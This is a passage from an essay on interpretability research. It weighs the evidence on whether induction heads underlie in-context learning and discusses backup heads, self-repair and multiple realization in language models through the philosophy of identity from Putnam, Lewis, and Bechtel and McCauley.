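One possible reason is that growing the model copied early induction heads into later layers. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer network, which were already good at induction before the first duplication. Yin and Steinhardt's ranking held in models built quite differently from theirs, but the size of the gap isn't the same in all transformers.

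### Heads that change during training

Models might still need induction heads during training to develop few-shot learning, even if they rely on other heads afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, but kept rising long after induction scores had levelled off.

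Many of the heads that became function vector heads started with induction scores as high as those of the heads that stayed induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

One conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, a simpler mechanism that helps the model find a better one. Two findings support this. Heads change from induction heads into function vector heads during training but not the reverse, and ablating pure induction heads in a finished model has only a small effect. But some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not every function vector head has to start as an induction head.

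The other conjecture is that these heads are polysemantic and combine induction with something else. A head's induction score could fall because it now also attends to other things, even if it can still do induction. This would explain why the two scores are related. Yin and Steinhardt doubt the conjecture because it suggests that the combination should matter, yet function vector heads with little induction still matter a great deal. Their objection is reasonable for function vector heads as a group, but it doesn't show what happened inside the heads that changed.

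Şahin and colleagues tested the developmental idea by making induction less useful during training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model as usual but ignored its loss on any token it could predict by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. They call the method HAPAX.

The method reduced copying, as intended. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%, so the drop wasn't caused by having fewer tokens to learn from. The HAPAX model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, without the usual sudden change.

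The HAPAX model still averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded examples with the same answer as the question, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The two models acquired the ability at about the same time, and function vector heads still formed and mattered in the HAPAX model.

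This is strong evidence that few-shot learning of this kind doesn't need strong induction heads to form abruptly, but it doesn't rule out a role for the weaker ones that remained. The main results also come from one training run per method, and accuracy was low overall, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

In three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, the ordinary model scored much higher, at 39.2% against 9.4%. Excluding examples with the same answer lowered its score to 4.7%, so it had evidently relied on copying answers from the prompt. This supports the idea that Crosbie and Shutova found large effects partly because their tasks allowed such copying.

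Şahin and colleagues also found that the token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model but not in the HAPAX model. When they used only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be predicted by copying, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the two models no longer differed significantly. So the sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues reported mostly reflects the model learning to copy.

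Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention, encouraging induction by adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and there were slightly more of them, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text had 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the model trained with the added sequences, and it did better on a set of simple few-shot tasks. Since more induction accompanied better few-shot learning at this size, only the results from the smaller models support the title's claim.

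Sabry and Belz's ablations show why a high induction score isn't enough. In their billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, removing the top induction heads in each layer lowered performance on the simple tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. In the model trained with extra repeated sequences, the drop was 14.5%, compared with 2.6%. They take the smaller drop as a sign that the added induction heads were partly redundant. They didn't exclude function vector heads, and several of the tasks involve selecting an item from the prompt, so these results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's.

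### Induction on words and rules

All of these studies identify induction heads by how they treat individual tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. For example, the word "cardinals" consists of the tokens "card" and "inals". If a head copies only the next token, inserting its output into a new prompt should make "card" more likely. If the output also makes "inals" more likely, the head seems to carry the whole word.

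Feucht and colleagues separately ablated the token-copying heads and the concept heads in Llama-2-7B. Without the token-copying heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings but did much better at translation. Without the concept heads, it could still copy nonsense but became much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Removing either kind had little effect on copying English words, which suggests that the model can copy them with either kind of head.

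Other experiments support this interpretation. When the researchers ablated 32 token-copying heads, the model paraphrased passages it would otherwise have repeated exactly, for instance replacing "in many cases" with "many times". They also took the output of concept heads while a model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads' output seems to represent meaning independently of language.

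Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept induction heads may matter more than token-copying heads for in-context learning in general. If so, a broader version of the original hypothesis might still hold despite the ablations by Yin and Steinhardt, who selected heads for matching identical tokens. But translation and synonyms cover only part of few-shot learning, and none of these studies compared concept heads with function vector heads across a wide range of tasks.

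Function vectors may themselves come from a more abstract kind of induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that function vector heads largely overlap with "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern such as ABA whatever the tokens are. In its test of this connection in Gemma 2 2B, adding the function vector for ABA to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, and adding the one for ABB raised it from 11% to 89%.

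If symbolic induction heads produce the information in the function vector, supplying the vector should make those heads unnecessary. With the vector supplied, ablating seven of them left accuracy at 89% on ABB but lowered it to 65% on ABA, so the vector fully replaced their contribution for ABB but only partly for ABA. This result covers only two rules in one model, but it gives a reason to doubt that induction and function vectors are entirely separate mechanisms.

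The label "function vector head" may also need revision. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive each head was to the labels in the examples. Some of these heads supported the correct answer and others worked against it, so a head can respond strongly to the examples without helping the model learn from them.

### Refuted, narrowed and surviving claims

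The evidence refutes the claim that token-matching induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in transformers generally. In ordinary models with more than a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing many of these heads had little more effect than removing random ones, as long as they kept the strongest function vector heads. Olsson and colleagues hadn't measured few-shot accuracy, so the evidence mainly refutes a conclusion that others drew from their work. The results of HAPAX training also refute the idea that abstractive few-shot learning can't develop until induction heads suddenly appear.

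Later work has narrowed, but not refuted, the hypothesis that Olsson and colleagues actually stated about the token-loss difference in large models. Induction heads affect this measure more than function vector heads do in most of the models tested, and the measure's sudden rise during training comes mostly from copying. Neither finding shows that induction heads account for most of the difference in a large model. They could matter more than function vector heads and still account for less than half of it, because feedforward layers and other heads may also contribute.

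The claim that induction heads produce in-context learning still holds for small attention-only models. Ablating these heads removes nearly all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and researchers can trace the mechanism in the weights. In larger models, induction heads remain important for copying from the prompt, including copying labels in some few-shot tasks.

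## One function carried out by many different parts

Multiple realization means that different structures can carry out the same function. A pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time, although they have almost nothing physical in common. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in 1967 when he argued against the view that mental states such as pain are physical states of the brain. If that view were right, Putnam argued, every creature that feels pain would have to be capable of the same physical state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses probably all feel pain, but their brains differ so much that they are unlikely to share such a state. Putnam concluded that pain is better defined by its role, meaning what causes it and what it leads to.

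### Type identity and token identity

Putnam's argument counts against type identity, the claim that every instance of a function is an instance of one kind of part. It is compatible with token identity, the claim that each particular instance is some particular part or event. (Here "token" means a particular instance, not a unit of text.) For example, one person's toothache may be a particular event in that person's brain, while an octopus's pain is a quite different kind of event.

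A token identity claim about a network covers a single case, for example that a certain head's activity was the retrieval of "ley" when a two-layer model completed "Dursley" in one passage. Tracing that case is enough to support the claim. The claim that induction heads are the mechanism of in-context learning needs type identity, because it is about a kind of head and a kind of ability in transformers generally. A single transformer that learns from context in some other way would refute it, and the function vector heads of larger models seem to provide such cases for few-shot learning.

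The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam by limiting each identity claim to one kind of creature, so that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. The claim about induction heads that still holds is limited in the same way, to small attention-only transformers. But this helps only if the function is carried out in only one way within the group, and a single language model often carries out the same function in several ways.

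### Backup heads

The clearest example is the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including three name movers. They measured performance as the model's raw score for the correct name, before conversion to a probability, minus its raw score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56.

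They then ablated all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy "Mary". They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Heads that do different things in the intact model can therefore all copy "Mary" once the name movers are ablated.

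The intact circuit also finds the first occurrence of the repeated name in two ways. Besides the induction heads, it has duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information carried by both kinds of head, performance fell almost as much as when they altered the signal later in the circuit. Changing the name but not its position had little effect.

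Redundancy makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete. If a model computes an answer in two separate circuits but needs only one, a researcher who finds one will see that it does the task as well as the whole model, and may miss the other. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, in which the circuit should still perform about as well as the whole model after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Their circuit, which reached 87% of the model's performance, passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original score difference of 3.56.

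### Self-repair after ablation

Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a network make up for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards robustness. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout isn't necessary for it.

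Researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Later feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

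McGrath and colleagues use a small formula to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. Let x be a part's contribution, which normally equals u, and let the output be

y = x + f

where f is the contribution of a later part. Suppose f is 0 while x is intact and u when x is missing. The output is then u with or without x, because the later part is a backup. Now suppose f is always −x. The output is then 0 with or without x, because the later part cancels whatever x adds. Ablating x changes nothing in either case, although x produces the output in one and contributes nothing to it in the other.

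Layers often partly cancel each other even in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tended to partly cancel what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models.

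In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and very uneven. The loss of the same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on another, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

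Some of this repair doesn't involve another part taking over. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head whose output agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, so everything that remains counts for more. The change in the score is

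(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalization alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalization, but treat this as a rough figure because the amount of repair varies so much. Some self-repair also comes from neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is gone. Neither mechanism is multiple realization, because nothing else performs the head's function.

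A small ablation effect doesn't show that a part lacked the function, because a backup may have taken over when the part was removed. Similarly, if Anna's stone breaks a bottle a moment before Ben's would have hit it, Anna broke the bottle even though it would have broken without her.

Neuroscientists have dealt with this by disabling the suspected backup too. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered with help from the other half. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover in time. The equivalent in a network is to ablate a head together with the heads that might replace it.

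Self-repair also weakens one argument against induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the induction heads that weren't also strong function vector heads, the effect was small, but other heads may have compensated. Compensation is unlikely to explain all of this result, because ablating function vector heads the same way did a lot of damage. Self-repair would have to work much better for induction heads than for function vector heads to account for the difference.

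### Many circuits in one network

Researchers may also find several circuits for one function because their tests are too weak to rule out the wrong ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in networks small enough to try every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

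An explanation of this network has to state which neurons and connections carry out the computation, and which logical operation each neuron performs. For inputs A and B, the network might compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second is false. Or it might compute "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true.

Méloux and colleagues removed different sets of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed every consistent way of reading the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, and found 45,543 readings, an average of 536 per circuit. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations matched the algorithms' steps. They checked each match by swapping activations between inputs, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

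There are so many readings partly because a neuron's activation can take many values, whereas a logical operation gives only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron with inputs A and B has an activation of 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if any activation above 0.25 counts as 1, and "A and B" if only activations above 0.75 do.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers. XOR has only four possible inputs on which to test an explanation, so richer tasks might rule out more of them. Still, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed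 the tests.

The researchers suggest that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since any explanation that allows it may be enough. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network carries out needs stricter tests, and choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several circuits in GPT-2 that could each complete the "Mary and John" sentences. They searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. With either set, the model always ranked the correct name higher, yet the sets had only 96 connections in common, or 4.1% of all the connections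 in the two sets. When they ran 20 searches, only 11 connections were in every set.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task and that, unlike backup heads, all of them are active in normal operation. But their test shows only that each mechanism is sufficient when the rest of the model is switched off, not that the intact model relies on it.

Their smallest set, for example, has only three connections, which run from the input through the first feedforward layer and one attention head to the output. It scores the correct name higher than the other name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to, so in the intact circuit it lowers the score of "Mary", the correct answer. In the three-connection version, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to every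 word equally and lowers "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". This would produce the correct answer, but the intact model doesn't seem to work this way.

Another of their results suggests that some of the variety comes from testing circuits too loosely. With a different search method, the smallest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to choose the correct name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token. Chen and colleagues think the stricter requirement merely preserves connections that serve the model's general output rather than this task. Either way, the number of circuits a researcher finds depends partly on how precisely they specify the behaviour.

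### Any algorithm in any network

To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. The usual test, called causal abstraction, requires that changing a step of the algorithm changes the answer in the same way as changing the corresponding activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task passes this test in any network that solves the task.

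The proof also requires that every layer keep enough information to identify the input exactly, and that for every possible answter some setting of the layer's activations produces it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that most real networks come close to meeting these conditions.

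Under them, the translation can act as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs from the activations, store the answer the algorithm would give after the intervention, and supply activations that make the network give that answer. The answer then comes from the translation, so passing the test gives no information about how the network works.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments suggest that this isn't necessary. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that works out the order of the names in a "Mary and John" sentence and then chooses the answer. With a complicated enough translation, untrained Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm 100% of the time.

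Putnam argued similarly in 1988 that, on a loose enough definition, every physical system, even a rock, carries out every finite computation. A common reply is that a system carries out a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. Sutter and colleagues' test already includes other circumstances, through interventions, and any algorithm can still pass it.

Restricting the translation can avoid this result, for example by allowing it only to rotate the activations, so that each step of the algorithm corresponds to one or more directions. With this restriction, the match improved during training roughly as the model's ability did, and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. But the restriction assumes that networks represent everything as directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they represent some concepts in other ways.

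Researchers can also test the translation on sentences containing names they didn't use to fit it. Even the complicated translation did badly on these sentences, as one would expect of a lookup table. This is a good reason to distrust a translation tested only on familiar examples, though success on new names wouldn't prove that the algorithm is the only one that fits.

### Algorithms that outlast their parts

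An explanation of what a head does can also stop holding as the network changes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the "Mary and John" circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this ability late in training as a head in a later layer became better at it. The model's performance remained stable through these changes.

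Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one, they measured what share of the total effect at that step came from the kinds of head expected to carry it out. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed stable after the circuit formed, even as individual heads gained and lost their roles.

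Larger models used much the same algorithm, but not always the same kinds of head. The smallest model detected the repeated name without the duplicate-token heads in the larger models' circuits. Different parts can therefore carry out the same step in different models and at different times in one model's training. Yin and Steinhardt also studied the Pythia models, where they saw induction heads turn into function vector heads.

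This is good evidence that the algorithm is more stable than the heads, because the shares could have fallen when the heads changed. But the evidence covers only one simple task, in one family of models trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues didn't compare models trained from different random starting weights. That comparison would show whether training reliably produces this algorithm or whether these models merely keep it once they have it.

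Hu and colleagues recommend treating the level of an explanation as a hypothesis and looking for the level that stays the same when conditions change. They cite a similar finding that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features, while the wider subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. The differences between individual features fit the evidence that there is no single correct dictionary.

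Describing a function as an algorithm means giving up type identity, the claim that the function is the same thing as one kind of part. If different heads can copy the remaining name, the function of copying it is not identical to any one of them, although a single head may do the copying on a particular sentence. In-context learning might likewise depend on a general form of induction that finds an earlier parallel case and reuses what followed it. Heads that match tokens, concepts or abstract patterns could then all implement this induction. That claim would need a definition of induction narrow enough to exclude some ways of learning from context, and a limit on which mappings between the algorithm and a network count as finding it there.

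## Whether the indiscernibility of identicals can test these claims

Let C be a part of a network and F the function that somebody says C is. The indiscernibility of identicals gives the following argument against the claim that C is F.

1. If C is F, then everything true of C is true of F.
2. Something is true of C that is not true of F.
3. Therefore C is not F.

The argument is valid, so its force depends on whether anyone can find a real difference between C and F.

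One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is strongly active for the front of a car even when there is no cat in the picture, so the claim that it is the network's cat detector is false if a cat detector must stay inactive without a cat. The neuron may still help the network recognise cats in combination with other neurons.

The corresponding claim about induction heads is that heads which match identical tokens are the mechanism of few-shot learning in large language models. Ablating that mechanism should do a lot of harm, but Yin and Steinhardt's ablations of these heads did little when they spared the strongest function vector heads. Self-repair makes this difference less certain than the one for the neuron. HAPAX training provides a difference that doesn't rely on ablation, since the model learned abstractive tasks with fewer and weaker induction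 heads.

### The role and its occupant

As it stands, the argument proves too much. A neuron has incoming weights and the concept of a cat has none, so the argument would show, without any experiment, that no neuron could be "cat".

Philosophers of mind have had the same dispute. In 1961 Jerome Shaffer argued that experiences can't be brain events, because brain events have a location and experiences don't. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis (1966) saw no good reason to believe that experiences lack a location, and explained what an identity theory should compare.

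Lewis's example is a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that setting the combination typically causes and that typically makes the lock open when pulled. Taking the lock apart reveals a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. This alignment has exactly the causes and effects that define being unlocked, so in these locks the two are one state. The pattern of causes and effects is the role, and the alignment of the slots is its occupant.

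In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis wrote the reasoning out for a mental state M, a neural state N and a causal role R:

M = the occupant of R (by the definition of M)

N = the occupant of R (according to physiology)

Therefore M = N

A network's cat detector is likewise whatever becomes active because of cats and makes the network more likely to answer "cat". If experiments show that one neuron does this, that neuron is the cat detector. The comparison is therefore between the neuron and the occupant of this role, not between the neuron and the concept of a cat or the activity of detecting. An occupant can have weights, so the neuron's weights no longer count as a difference. The neuron's response to car fronts still does, because it concerns what the occupant would have to do.

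Lewis also distinguishes a state from the attribute of being in whatever state fills the role. Two networks can share the attribute of having a dog detector even if different neurons detect dogs in each. A difference between those neurons is no reason to deny that each is its own network's dog detector.

We can speak of "the" occupant of a role only if exactly one thing fills it. Lewis imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder and describes what each did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, the listeners must conclude that X is Plum. If it is also true of Green, White and Scarlet, "X" names nobody. The same problem arises in GPT-2, where three heads are name movers, so "the name mover" doesn't pick out any one of them. A researcher could say that the three heads fill the role together, or define a narrower role for each,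 but those would be new claims that need their own evidence.

### Differences in what people know

In a traditional example, a son knows who his father is but not who the masked man in front of him is, and concludes that the masked man isn't his father. This inference, called the masked-man fallacy, fails because the supposed difference is in what the son knows, not in the man he is looking at.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* separates Leibniz's law, which is about things, from a rule that lets a speaker replace one name for a thing with another. The rule can fail even though the law holds. For example, the painter Giorgione was also called Barbarelli. "Giorgione is so-called because of his size" is true, but replacing "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli" makes it false, because "so-called" then refers to a different name, even though the man is the same.

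Facts about labels and about researchers' knowledge therefore can't refute an identity claim about a network. Olah and colleagues were puzzled by InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors until they found a description for them. If these neurons help to find the edges of objects, they already did so while the researchers were puzzled. The result of an ablation can refute an identity claim, because the output with a neuron set to zero is the same whatever anyone calls the neuron. The result does depend on the method of ablation, so a fair comparison uses the same method throughout.

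With other random starting weights, a different neuron might have become the network's dog detector, whereas this neuron could never have been a different neuron. This seems to be a less obvious case of something true of the detector and false of the neuron. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case, supposing there are nine planets. The number of planets could have been larger or smaller, while 3² could only have been 9, but it doesn't follow that the number of planets isn't 3². "The number of planets" is a description that would pick out another number in other circumstances, just as "the dog detector" would pick out another neuron. So the fact that another neuron could have been the dog detector doesn't show that this one isn't.

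### Approximate claims and untried inputs

Leibniz's law is all-or-nothing, but evidence about networks nearly always comes in degrees. Part of this mismatch is harmless, because doubts about the premises carry over to the conclusion. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that a neuron is active for car fronts, and 90% sure that the network's cat detector is not. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 20%, so the researcher should be at least 80% sure that the neuron is not the cat detector.

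Approximately correct claims are harder to test with this law. Redwood's best simplified accounts of two induction heads recovered most of the lost performance but not all of it, so they were not exactly right. If we applied the law strictly, we would have to reject them just as we would reject an account that recovered nothing.

Lewis answers this by letting the names in a story refer to the people who nearly fit it, as long as one group fits better than any other and fits well enough. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is true of nobody, but "Y" still names the person who went. Lewis also defines roles by typical causes and effects, which allows a few exceptions. A neuron could therefore be a dog detector even if it occasionally fires on a wolf. But "well enough" has no general definition, and Lewis admits that near-realization is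 hard to analyse. Unless researchers decide before the experiment how much error they will accept, they can dismiss any difference as small.

The result also depends on which inputs somebody thinks to try. McCauley and Bechtel (2001), in *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory*, point out the same limit in brain research, where scientists can test only the stimuli they think of. Cells in the visual area V4 respond to the wavelength of light, but researchers still disagree about whether processing colour is the area's main function.

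This limit matters much more when a claim passes the test than when it fails. One confirmed difference refutes an identity claim whatever other inputs researchers try, but finding no difference supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough.

Refutations are also limited, because they depend on which inputs the definition of the role covers. GPT-2's name movers behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens, but not in sentences about Mary and John. Whether this disqualifies them depends on whether the role covers random tokens, ordinary text or both. If the definition leaves this open, a critic and a defender can agree on the experimental facts and still draw opposite conclusions.

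### A wrong label and a surviving identity

A difference can refute one identity claim without refuting a closely related one. The supposed golden retriever detector, for example, may still be the network's floppy-ear detector. The argument refutes only the claim that the part is the function as described, so refuting a label doesn't show that the part has no single function. Olah defended induction heads on similar grounds.

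A researcher could rescue any claim by adding each input that contradicts it to the label, so that a "cat" neuron becomes a "cats or car fronts" neuron. A revised label deserves credit when it correctly predicts something that nobody used in revising it. If the label is "floppy ears", for example, the neuron should respond to a lop-eared rabbit, which a researcher can check. A label that only lists the inputs that have activated the neuron so far gives no reason to expect any particular response to a rabbit.

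### When nobody finds a difference

Passing every test doesn't prove identity, because inferring identity from the lack of any difference requires the converse principle, the identity of indiscernibles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the best-known argument against that principle, which Max Black published in 1952. Black imagined a universe containing only two iron spheres with the same diameter, colour and temperature. If such a universe is possible, two different things can have all the same qualities. The spheres would still differ if being that very sphere counted as a property, but counting such properties makes the principle trivial, since it would then mean only that different things are different.

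A neural network can contain two neurons that are much like Black's spheres. Suppose an engineer halves a neuron's outgoing weights and adds an exact copy of the neuron to the same layer. The network's output stays the same. The two neurons are distinct, but they have the same activation on every input, and removing either one changes the output in the same way. Comparing their activations or effects therefore could not show that one of them, rather than the other, is the network's dog detector.

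The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a related objection in 1966. He argued that no observation could support an identity between two things without equally supporting the claim that they always occur together. McCauley and Bechtel accept this as a point of logic, but reply that a correlation needs explaining and an identity explains it. If being unlocked is the alignment of the slots, nobody has to explain why the two always go together. McCauley and Bechtel conclude that an identity is supported by the successful hypotheses it leads to.

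That is a reason to take well-tested identities seriously, but correlations can have other explanations. For instance, induction heads and the jump in the token-loss difference may appear together in training because they have a common cause.

### Identity as a starting point

Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, use the indiscernibility of identicals differently, to find what needs further research. On their theory, scientists adopt an identity early, as a hypothesis that guides their work. Whatever is true of a thing under one description must be true of it under another, so a mismatch between two descriptions suggests that one of them is wrong or incomplete. Scientists can then investigate the mismatch and needn't give up the identity.

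Their main example is vision. In the late nineteenth century, most researchers placed visual processing in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, partly because damage there impaired sight. They later identified visual processing with one area of that lobe, now called V1. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that V1's cells respond to bars at particular angles. This confirmed that V1 is a visual area, but its analysis was too elementary to account for the perception of complex shapes, so visual processing had to involve more than V1. Other researchers found further areas with their own maps of the visual field, and cells that respond to colour or to movement in one direction. By 1982 Mortimer Mishkin and Leslie Ungerleider had proposed two pathways, one for what an object is and one for where it is. Psychologists then used the proposal to revise their theories of perception.

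The history of induction heads fits this pattern well. If the heads are the mechanism of in-context learning, the two should appear at the same time in training. Olsson and colleagues checked this, among other things. When later experiments on few-shot learning produced mismatches, researchers revised their accounts of both in-context learning and the heads. They separated two abilities that had shared the name "in-context learning" and distinguished heads that match tokens from heads that match concepts or encode tasks.

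Concept neurons fit less well. Mismatches such as the cat-and-car neuron did lead researchers to study superposition and then learned features. But researchers mostly revised the parts, keeping familiar human concepts as the functions and looking for units that matched them better. There were exceptions, such as the high-low frequency detectors.

Wright, Colombo and Beard (2017), in *HIT and brain reward function*, doubt that scientists begin with identity claims. They examined early research on reward in the brain, in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a bar thousands of times for electrical stimulation of certain regions. Olds named one bundle of fibres the brain's "pleasure center". In the scientific papers, Wright and colleagues found claims that stimulation and reward are correlated, that reward has a location in the brain, and that stimulation causes reward,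 but no claim that pleasure is identical with activity in those fibres. They make the same complaint about a brain area for faces. Its discoverers wrote that the area is selectively "involved in" perceiving faces, and defenders of the heuristic theory reported this as an identity.

They mainly argue that locating an activity in a part differs from equating the two. Some dopamine neurons fire in bursts, but bursting isn't identical to those neurons, and many other cells also burst.

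Wright and colleagues also argue that true identities are necessary, so a provisional one can't be an identity. This argument is weaker, because "provisional" describes how much researchers know. A mathematician can conjecture an equation before anyone has a proof, even though the equation is either necessarily true or necessarily false.

The complaint about misreported claims applies to interpretability too. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be the mechanism for *most* in-context learning, which is weaker than an identity claim, and Le and colleagues reported how accurately a neuron classified pictures of cats. The identity claims come largely from reading labels such as "cat neuron" literally. A weaker hypothesis, that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning, would have led researchers to run the same ablations and would have failed in the same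 way. So although mismatches clearly led to both revisions, the hypothesis they corrected didn't have to be an identity.

### Functions without identity

Several accounts of function avoid identity altogether. The most influential is from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). As *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* explains, Cummins takes a part's function to be its causal contribution to the workings of some system. We explain a capacity of the system by breaking it down into simpler capacities, organised in a particular way, and these simpler capacities are the functions of the parts that have them. A function is therefore relative to an analysis of some capacity of the whole system.

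In an analysis of a language model's capacity to continue a repeated name, an induction head's function is to copy whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. In an analysis of translation, the same head's function may be to find the word that the model should translate next. On this account, there is no contradiction in one head having two functions or three heads sharing one. The cat-and-car neuron can be a cat signal in one analysis and a car signal in another.

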